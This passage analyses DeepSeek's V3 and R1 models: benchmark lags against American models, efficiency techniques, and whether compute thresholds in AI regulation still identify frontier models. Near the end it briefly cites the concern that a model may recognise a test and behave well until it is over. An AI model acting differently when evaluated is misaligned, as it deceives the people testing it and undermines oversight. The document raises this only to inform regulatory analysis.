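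A table that CAISI published in December 2025, with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, allows a fairer comparison. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4:

| Benchmark | What it measures | R1 (January) | R1-0528 (May) | Claude Opus 4 (May) | GPT-5 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
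| OTIS-AIME 2025 | A mock version of the AIME | 58.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 25.4 | 44.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 16.7 | 35.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known security flaws | 26.7 | 36.0 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

In the same week, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead of Anthropic's in science and mathematics, and far behind it in software and security work. The three software and security tests require a model to take many steps, use tools and react to the results, and the original R1 did especially badly on them. Regulators worry about these abilities because a model that can carry out a cyberattack is more dangerous than one that can answer exam questions.

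CAISI measured 72.6% for R1 on GPQA, close to the 71.5% DeepSeek had reported. Their results differ much more on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 and CAISI measured 25.4%. Part of the difference comes from how the tests were run. DeepSeek used Agentless, a fixed procedure that guides the model through each repair. CAISI (2026) also notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits.

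R1's 58.3% on the mock AIME is also well below the 79.8% that DeepSeek reported for the 2024 competition. Contamination could explain some of the gap, but so could harder questions on the mock exam, and the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Later measurements

CAISI has since developed its own way of measuring the lag, which it borrowed from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

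chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting each subject area equally. It then looks up when American models reached the same ability.

By this method, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it matched American models only two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so DeepSeek had not simply inflated its numbers. The two assessments differed mostly because they used different tests. On PortBench, a private test of translating code between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6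 scored 63%.

This is a reason to treat the comparisons in the V3 and R1 reports as somewhat favourable to DeepSeek, even if every score is accurate. Epoch AI's index may have the same bias, because it relies on public benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores. It also points out that leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models, as OpenAI did with o3. V3 and R1 may therefore have trailed the frontier by more than six and four months, respectively.

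More recent estimates vary with the method and the group of models:

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models against best models overall, since 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese against American, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models | About 8 months |
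| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models against best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

The latest Epoch AI figure uses a generous rule that counts an open model as caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found roughly the same lag, with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

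Some analysts think the gap has since closed. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only the two newest American models.

British and American government testers found a larger gap in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3, a Chinese model, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. K3 also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, while the best models succeeded in about 20. Like R1, K3 was close to the frontier on general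 benchmarks but well behind on this kind of practical work.

Newer models have long surpassed V3, R1 and all the models DeepSeek compared them with. In August 2025, less than seven months after R1 came out, even the smallest version of GPT-5 scored slightly higher than R1 on Epoch AI's index. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the top score of 159.4, almost 20 points above R1's. Stronger models have come out since.

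## How did so little compute go so far?

DeepSeek needed little compute for V3 because it used only part of the model on each token, trained the model on an extra prediction task and selected its data carefully. It also sped up the computation on its chips, which saved time and money but didn't reduce the FLOP. For R1, it added a fairly short stage of reinforcement learning that trained the model to reason at length, which shifted some of the compute from training to use. V3 was far more efficient than Llama 3.1, but only about as efficient as one would expect from the industry's rate of progress.

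A compute threshold responds differently to each technique:

| Technique | Benefit | Effect on the training FLOP count |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | Less arithmetic per token | Much lower |
| Predicting an extra token | More learning from the same text | About 4% higher |
| Better data | Less training for a given capability | Lower for that capability |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Less time, memory and money | None |
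| Sending data during calculations | Less time and money | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Better reasoning | Slightly higher |
| Long written reasoning | Better answers | None, because it happens in use |

### Less arithmetic for the same capability

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. V3 instead scores the 256 selectable experts in a layer for each token, runs the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Earlier mixture-of-experts models tended to have fewer, larger experts. Having many small ones lets V3 combine them more flexibly for the same amount of arithmetic.

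This design can waste parameters if most tokens go to the same few experts, because the others then learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the choice of experts, and lowered that bonus whenever the expert had received too many tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test of this method on a model with 229 billion parameters. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 70.7% to 74.5%, but its score on MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

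A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text as V3, would need

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 18 times V3's 3.3 × 10^24. This overstates the saving, because such a model would almost certainly be better than V3. A fairer comparison is with a dense model that is only as good. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate from earlier research that a mixture-of-experts needs half as much compute as a dense model for the same performance. By that estimate, a dense model as good as V3 would take about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for example with 74 billion parameters and the same text. It would still be below the EU threshold.

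The factor of two is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues did not test it themselves, and V3's small experts may save more compute than older designs did. Llama 3 70B is very close to this hypothetical dense model in both size and compute, yet V3 is much better. Either V3's design saves more than half the compute, or much of its advantage has other causes.

Some of the efficiency came from the extra prediction task, which let DeepSeek get more out of the same data. In a test on another 229-billion-parameter model, the task added little to the FLOP count but raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5% to 53.7%. Other scores changed much less, and MMLU fell by about a point.

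DeepSeek disclosed less about its data. For V3, it used a higher share of mathematics and programming than for its previous model, V2, covered more languages and removed more redundant text. It published no experiment measuring the effect of these changes, but the scores of the base models, before fine-tuning, give some indication. V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 61.6% to 49.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 65.2% to 54.9% on HumanEval, a programming test. Llama did better on several tests of common sense and reading, as one might expect if DeepSeek had favoured mathematics and code. But V3 also came very close to Llama at predicting ordinary text, with about a tenth of the compute, so its efficiency extended beyond those subjects.

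A later experiment suggests that data can matter more than design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, describes small models that combine open designs and public data sets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The experiment's largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 1/300,000 of V3's training compute. Data quality may matter less at V3's size, because large models have more capacity to spare for mediocre text.

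### Less time and money for the same arithmetic

The 8-bit arithmetic in most of V3's training saved time, but 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values. Scaling a whole table of numbers to fit its largest entry removes most of the small entries' precision. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, typically of 128, so an extreme value affected only its own group.

DeepSeek also found that the H800 adds up the products of 8-bit numbers too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. It therefore moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of its level with 16-bit training.

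Communication was just as big a problem, because sending data between V3's experts took about as long as the calculations. Chips that alternated between the two would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which splits the work into small pieces and feeds batches of text into the chain of chips from both ends. A chip can then calculate for one batch while exchanging data for another.

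Lowering the cost of each FLOP can even bring a model closer to a compute threshold, because a company with a fixed budget can then afford more FLOP.

V3 also uses a compressed form of attention, which Amodei singled out as particularly innovative. When a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and V3 compresses them to save memory. The compression makes long answers cheaper to serve but adds arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that when V3 is writing, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

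### Reasoning added after pre-training

In R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek compared each answer to a question with the others in its group of 16:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

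The method therefore works much better on a model that is already fairly good. R1-Zero started with a success rate of 15.6% on AIME. If all questions were equally hard, 93% of groups of 16 answers would include at least one correct answer at that rate, compared with 15% at a success rate of 1%. Much of R1-Zero's ability thus depended on V3's pre-training.

R1-Zero's final AIME score of 77.9% was far above the average human competitor's, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek reached that score with 101,000 GPU hours, less than 4% of what V3's pre-training took.

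The gain was narrower than the AIME score suggests. R1-Zero completed only 12.2% of the code-editing tasks in Aider-Polyglot, far fewer than V3. The final R1 overtook V3 only after further training, including fine-tuning on general and software-engineering data.

Amodei thought R1 was much less interesting than V3 as engineering. In January 2025, companies were still spending so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million could bring "huge gains". He expected this phase to end as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, and quoted the ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, as calling R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1".

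### More compute at the time of use

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, to thousands of tokens. The model got more questions right when it checked its work and tried other approaches, so its answers lengthened even though DeepSeek had not asked for long ones. It has to repeat this work for every question. The computation a model uses to answer questions is called inference compute, and a threshold for training compute doesn't include it.

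At the lengths typical of R1-Zero's training, Epoch AI estimated about 4 operations per active parameter for each token written. An 8,000-token answer then takes

4 × 37 billion × 8,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP,

about 30 times as much as a 500-token answer without long reasoning. After roughly 3.5 billion such answers, DeepSeek would have spent as much compute on answering questions as on training V3 and R1.

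Users can also get better results by using more inference compute. Without further training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when it answered each problem several times and the most common answer counted.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much pre-training this kind of reasoning can replace. It works out how the scores of OpenAI's models rise with pre-training compute, then calculates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several science and mathematics tests, and with Anthropic's models included, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the models' compute.

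Epoch AI compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking in use, which made the output 10 to 20 times as long. The benefit also depends on the task, as reasoning models did barely better than others at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

Epoch AI couldn't make the same estimate for V3 and R1, because it had too few DeepSeek models to work out how their scores rise with compute. V3 was also trained on data from the internal R1 model, which Epoch AI says was based on V2.5, and this would have made the comparison less clear.

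### Was V3 a break or on trend?

If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute / r^t.

When V3 came out, the best-known estimate of r was about three, which Anson Ho and colleagues had made in 2024 from hundreds of language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for it, recalculated with later data. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND cited a similar rate, a halving every eight months, in The Wire China in 2025 and saw DeepSeek's gains as part of "predictable industry trends".

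GPT-4 offers a rough test. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, about 2.3 years before DeepSeek released V3, with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching it in late 2024 should then have taken:

| Yearly reduction in compute | Compute to match GPT-4 in late 2024 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 4-fold | 7.9 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 3.1 × 10^23 |

Training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a 2.2-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have been enough to bring it down to that level. V3 was better than GPT-4, so this comparison understates its efficiency.

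*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a capability scale that can be used to correct for this. It combines the results of 38 benchmarks and gives GPT-4 a score of 1.60 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and 1.97. It does not list a score for V3, but Epoch AI's index, which uses the same method, places V3 between the two Claudes, which would put it at about 1.9. By the paper's central estimate of how scores rise with compute, the gain of about 0.3 from GPT-4 to V3 would take about six times as much compute if the methods stayed the same.

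With GPT-4's methods, a model as good as V3 would therefore have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek used about 36 times less, or a 4.7-fold reduction per year. This relies on an estimate of GPT-4's compute. If the true figure was half or twice that estimate, the yearly reduction would be about 3.5-fold or 6.3-fold. V3's yearly reduction was thus somewhat larger than the best-known estimate at the time, but well within that estimate's uncertainty.

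Amodei reached a similar conclusion from his guess that costs fall fourfold each year, and he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He says companies regularly find improvements that save a little compute, and occasionally one that cuts it by a factor of ten, then use the savings to train better models. His rate seems to include cheaper hardware and better use of it, so it covers 8-bit arithmetic as well as techniques that save FLOP.

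The main evidence that V3 broke from the trend is the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released only five months earlier. Even if the compute needed fell sixfold each year, five months would explain only a factor of about two, and the actual difference was roughly tenfold. Interconnects called V3 "extremely good on a per-FLOP comparison to peer models", and said this was probably true in comparison with some closed models too.

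That judgement is clearly right when V3 is compared with Llama. But Llama was a dense model with a conservative design, so it is a poor guide to what the leading companies could do. They don't publish their training compute, which makes the claim about closed models hard to test. Epoch AI guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind those companies in efficiency. V3 looks like a leap among open models, but there is no good evidence that it was a leap for the whole industry.

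### Newer estimates of the rate

Research since V3's release has not settled how fast algorithmic progress is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, based on how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of capability has fallen.

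| Source | Yearly reduction in training compute | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | Small models, 2019 to 2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | – | Small experiments and earlier research, extrapolated, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Models at the frontier of capability |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | A researcher's best guess, including post-training |
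| MIRI | 60-fold | – | Least compute for each capability level |

The two lowest estimates come from experiments, where researchers can change one thing at a time, while the others come from comparing released models that differ in many ways. MIRI's method also includes gains from distillation, because estimates of a student model's training compute usually leave out the teacher's.

The rate may also depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold in their smaller models to an extrapolated 77-fold at the scale of 2017's larger ones. Two changes whose benefits grow with compute, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, made up 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.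 Companies that train large models would then benefit more from the same ideas than companies that train small ones. However, the experiments used only a tiny fraction of V3's compute.

Epoch AI pointed out that the higher rates look odd when applied to V3. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly reduction in the compute needed would make V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. The two designs don't seem different enough for that. Epoch AI thinks better data and the growing benefits of scale explain much of the gap, but it isn't sure this explanation fits the numbers. Reasoning training is even harder to include in these estimates because companies publish so little about the compute they use for it.

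These rates describe the compute needed to train a model, not the price of using one. At R1's release, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margins, not to a more efficient model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of progress, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. But one of them comes from the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it is not independent evidence about training. Prices can fall because of competition or better ways of serving a model, even if training compute stays the same.

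## Did DeepSeek show that compute thresholds do not work?

DeepSeek showed that a compute threshold can't be the only test of whether a model is at the frontier. But the few models still ahead of R1 in January 2025 had probably been trained with more than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is evidence against many critics' stronger conclusion that compute is no longer a good indicator of capability. Compute also remains one of the few things a regulator can ask about before a model exists. How badly the EU threshold failed depends mostly on whether "frontier" means the best models at the time or a fixed level of capability.

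### The case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the general argument against fixed compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, before V3 came out. Hooker wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted", as Ansari reports. Better data, training methods and designs all change how much capability a developer gets from each operation, so a threshold that suits one year's models will be wrong for later ones. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), Hooker wanted thresholds to change with these advances and regulators to test for specific risks as well.

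DeepSeek gave critics of compute thresholds an example. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, published on the website Tech Policy Press in May 2025, Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 wrote that R1 undermined the idea that FLOP can reliably indicate an AI system's potential impact. The article disputes the assumptions that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model does more harm.

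DeepSeek is evidence only about the first. Van der Geest supports the second with cases such as the Dutch tax agency's simple risk-profiling algorithm, which wrongly flagged minorities and low-income families for benefits fraud and ruined some of them. No threshold for frontier models, however well chosen, would cover such a system. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) made a more legal version of the argument in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, written for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project. The paper objects that companies and officials end up arguing about whether a model has crossed the threshold instead of whether it is dangerous. It also argues that some companies will try to game the number, and that any stand-in for capability will cover some models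 that don't belong and leave out some that do.

Meyers and colleagues worry most about small models derived from large ones, which may inherit the original's risks while staying below the threshold. They treat DeepSeek as the leading case, writing that distillation "is considered to lie at the heart" of its success. That claim is weak, because OpenAI never published its evidence of distillation and R1-Zero learned to reason without example answers. But their concern doesn't depend on DeepSeek. On their reading of the European Commission's guidelines, a distilled version still counts as the original model if the original developer makes it, but not if a competitor does.

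The critics' combined argument is that the EU threshold excluded V3 and R1 but covered weaker models such as Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2.

### A filter, not a measure of risk

Defenders reply that nobody should use training compute to measure risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) presents it as an initial filter, which regulators use to pick out models that they then examine more closely by other means. On this view, a weak model above the threshold isn't much of a failure, because the closer examination will clear it.

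This answer works for Llama, but not for V3 and R1. Letting through too many models is the less serious error for a filter, because someone checks the models that pass but nobody checks the ones it removes. Meyers and colleagues point out that the AI Act makes it easier to add a model to the systemic-risk class than to take one out, which suggests that legislators worried more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one. By that standard, DeepSeek exposed the more serious kind of error, in which the filter removes models that should have been checked.

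The Act's remedy is designation, and R1 was an easy case in one respect, because it became famous within days and officials could notice it without a FLOP count. A less famous model with the same abilities could have gone unnoticed for much longer. But R1 became famous after its release, when anyone could already download it, so even a quick designation would have been too late for safeguards that must be in place before release.

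Meyers and colleagues would keep the threshold for now but give it less weight as the Commission's AI Office gains experience. They think it helped get the law started by avoiding a long argument about the vaguer criteria. They expect the number of companies with potentially dangerous models to stay small enough for the office to assess each one properly. In practice this is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, and the two groups disagree mostly about how soon regulators can do without the threshold.

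### The leaders can use the same methods

In late January 2025, Heim and Huang addressed DeepSeek directly in a reply published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. They distinguish two consequences of better training methods. In the "access effect", a developer with little compute reaches a capability that used to take more. In the "performance effect", a developer with a lot of compute uses the same methods to build a more capable model. If both happen, the most capable models will still come from the largest training runs, and a compute threshold will still cover them.

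The evidence from January 2025 mostly fits. o1 was the only public model that scored above R1, and OpenAI had already announced o3. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either, but Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. That suggests their base models were similarly strong, and GPT-4o probably took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This is only weak evidence that o3 used a similar amount, because OpenAI could have needed less compute to build an equally strong base model by then.

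DeepSeek's own behaviour also supports Heim and Huang. They quote its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese companies needed about four times as much compute to match foreign results, and that the problem was the chip embargo, not money. If DeepSeek thought it had made large training runs unnecessary, he wouldn't complain about the embargo. DeepSeek also used about three times as much compute for V4-Pro as for V3, and probably crossed the EU threshold. But five months later, V4.1-Flash outperformed V4-Pro with less than half the pre-training compute, so the access effect persisted too.

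What the reply leaves open is whether only the best model matters. If an ability is dangerous, it is just as dangerous when the leaders have moved on to something better. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A capability that first took C operations then comes within reach of a developer below a threshold T after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(r) years.

With r = 3, a developer could have matched GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, August 2022) with 10^25 FLOP by about April 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would become achievable with 10^25 after about two years, or after one year if r is 10. The threshold delays this kind of spread but doesn't prevent it, regardless of how much progress the leaders make.

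### Could regulators just move the threshold?

The AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that every law with such a threshold allow for this. The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the value. DeepSeek makes the need for updates obvious, but it is less clear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered.

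The threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same level of capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^25 in August 2024 would have had to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 by August 2026. By late 2028 it would reach 10^23, the Commission's rule of thumb for what counts as a general-purpose model, and would no longer separate frontier models from other general-purpose models.

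A compute threshold meant to single out the best current models has to rise over time, because more and more developers can afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number of new models above each threshold growing faster every year. Regulators could struggle to supervise that many models, and a lower threshold would add more.

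A threshold just low enough to include V3 would also be hard to apply. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be about a quarter below the fuller estimate of V3's compute, 3.9 × 10^24. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so DeepSeek could honestly have reported a figure above or below the threshold. At V3's efficiency and DeepSeek's assumed price, a pre-training run at the threshold would cost about $5 million. Many start-ups could pay that, although the EU threshold was supposed to be too expensive for them to reach.

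### Five models and three thresholds

A small example shows how much the definition of "frontier" matters. It uses V3, R1, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and the 2023 GPT-4, which is included as a weaker model above the EU threshold. The compute figures for both OpenAI models are third-party estimates. GPT-4's capability score is a rough conversion from Ho and colleagues' scale to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

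| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | about 124 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 |
| GPT-4o | about 4 × 10^25 | 129.3 |
| V3 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| R1 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 139.9 |

If "frontier" means at least as good as V3, roughly the leading handful of models in January 2025, the EU threshold sorts the five like this:

| | Frontier | Not frontier |
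|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^25 FLOP** | – | Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, GPT-4 |
| **Below 10^25 FLOP** | V3, R1 | – |

The critics' most damaging argument is that every model in the table is in the wrong place, but this is partly a result of how the sample was chosen. V3 and R1 were included because they were exceptions. Adding o1 would probably fill the empty cell at the top left, and adding almost any of the thousands of existing small models would fill the empty cell at the bottom right. The example can therefore show how the errors change, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

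The next table uses four definitions of "frontier". A miss is a frontier model below the threshold, and a false alarm is a weaker model above it.

| Meaning of "frontier" | Models that qualify | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the best public model, o1 | R1 | 4 false alarms | 1 miss, 3 false alarms | 1 miss |
| At least V3's level | V3, R1 | 3 false alarms | 2 misses, 3 false alarms | 2 misses |
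| At least GPT-4o's level | V3, R1, GPT-4o, Llama | 1 false alarm | 2 misses, 1 false alarm | 4 misses |
| At least GPT-4's level | All five | None | 2 misses | 5 misses |

R1 counts as matching o1 because their uncertainty ranges overlap, and Llama counts as matching GPT-4o because they are within a point of each other. The first definition moves as models improve. The last two are fixed levels, so a model that meets them will always meet them. V3's level could move or stay fixed, depending on whether a regulator updates it.

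The higher threshold does well on the first two definitions only because it covers none of the five models. Counting errors equally hides this. Suppose a miss costs as much as w false alarms. With V3's level as the bar, the total costs are

- 3 for a threshold of 3 × 10^24
- 3 + 2w for 10^25
- 2w for 10^26.

The lowest threshold is best if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The actual EU threshold is the worst of the three however misses are weighted against false alarms. If o1 is the bar, the lowest threshold is best only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

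The example makes the lowest threshold look better than it is, because all five models are fairly strong. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was much worse than V3. It would be another false alarm at a threshold of 3 × 10^24, as would many other models.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, so it seems to call for a relative definition. But the risks people cite for regulating these models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, depend on fixed levels of ability. V3 and R1 are now far behind the best models, so under a relative definition they are no longer frontier models, although they can still do everything they could in January 2025.

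### The alternatives

Researchers and companies have proposed several other ways to pick out frontier models. Most of them would have put V3 or R1 on the right side in January 2025, but several give an answer only after training:

| Test | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.1 405B | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes | Before training |
| Within 10 points of the best public model | Barely | Yes | No | After training |
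| Developer with a large AI budget | Yes, by outside estimates | Yes, by outside estimates | Yes | Before training |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Depends on the count | Depends on the count | Yes | Before training, if developers disclose the largest run |
| Tenfold credit for long reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | After training |
| Predicts text as well as Llama 3.1 405B | Just misses | Just misses | Yes | After pre-training |

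Testing for capability is the most direct option, and van der Geest proposes comparing each new model with the best ones at the time. In the table, a model passes if it scores within ten points of the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap of about seven months at the recent pace of progress. If o1 counts as the best model, the minimum score is 132.8, and V3 passes by 0.3 points. If the unreleased o3 counts instead, the minimum rises to 137.3 and V3 fails. A relative test therefore needs a rule for whether to count models that companies have announced but not released, and those they have kept secret.

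A fixed score that only a few models can reach now will soon be one that dozens can reach, just like a fixed number of FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before.

Whether R1 counts as a frontier model also depends on which ability is tested. It would have qualified on mathematics but fallen well short on cybersecurity. A test of dangerous abilities would suit regulators better than a general score, but it is harder to run. Osogami points out that testing for the worst risks can itself be dangerous, and that a model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Despite his objections to training compute, he thinks there is currently no better method for those risks.

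Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts a FLOP count for better methods. With GPT-4's methods as the baseline, V3's effective compute was about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the EU threshold. But that figure is based on V3's benchmark scores, so it is a capability measure expressed in FLOP, and nobody could have calculated it before DeepSeek trained the model.

Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users, which is easy to understand, hard to game, and not tied to any particular technology. Risk does grow with the number of people exposed, but the developer of an open model like R1 sees only the users of its own service, not those who run a downloaded copy. The count also starts at zero on the day of release, when safety testing would be most useful.

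A law could cover every developer with a large AI budget, regardless of the size of its models. DeepSeek would probably have qualified, since outsiders estimate that it spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The rule would apply before training, and regulators would not have to decide whether to count experiments and failed runs, since the budget includes both.

But those spending figures are only estimates, so a regulator would have needed access to DeepSeek's accounts. A budget rule also doesn't specify which of a company's models need testing. It would have covered Meta, which develops Llama, and any other rich company with a mediocre model.

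A threshold could move automatically if the law set it at, say, a tenth of the largest training run so far. If Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was the largest as of January 2025, the threshold would have been 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 is below that by the simple formula (3.3 × 10^24) but above it when attention and the other arithmetic the formula omits are included (3.9 × 10^24). If some company had secretly used 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have been back at 10^25 and V3 would have been well below it.

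This kind of rule should keep the number of covered models manageable, because the threshold rises as the leaders' training runs grow. But a rising threshold would also make the DeepSeek problem worse, since an efficient developer could do more while staying below a tenth of the leaders' compute.

R1 got much of its advantage over V3 from long reasoning, and the EU threshold does not count the compute this uses. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference scaling could "break this entire approach", since users could raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it by using more compute for each answer. It also notes that the gains from extra compute eventually stop, and that going further takes substantial research. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the United States and the EU take inference compute into account.

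One way would be to count the pre-training compute that reasoning models save. Epoch AI's central estimate was a tenfold saving, which would put R1 at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold, while V3 would stay below it. But Epoch AI's range ran from 1 to 100, and at the low end R1 would also stay below the threshold, so the estimate is too uncertain for a regulator to defend a legal classification based on it.

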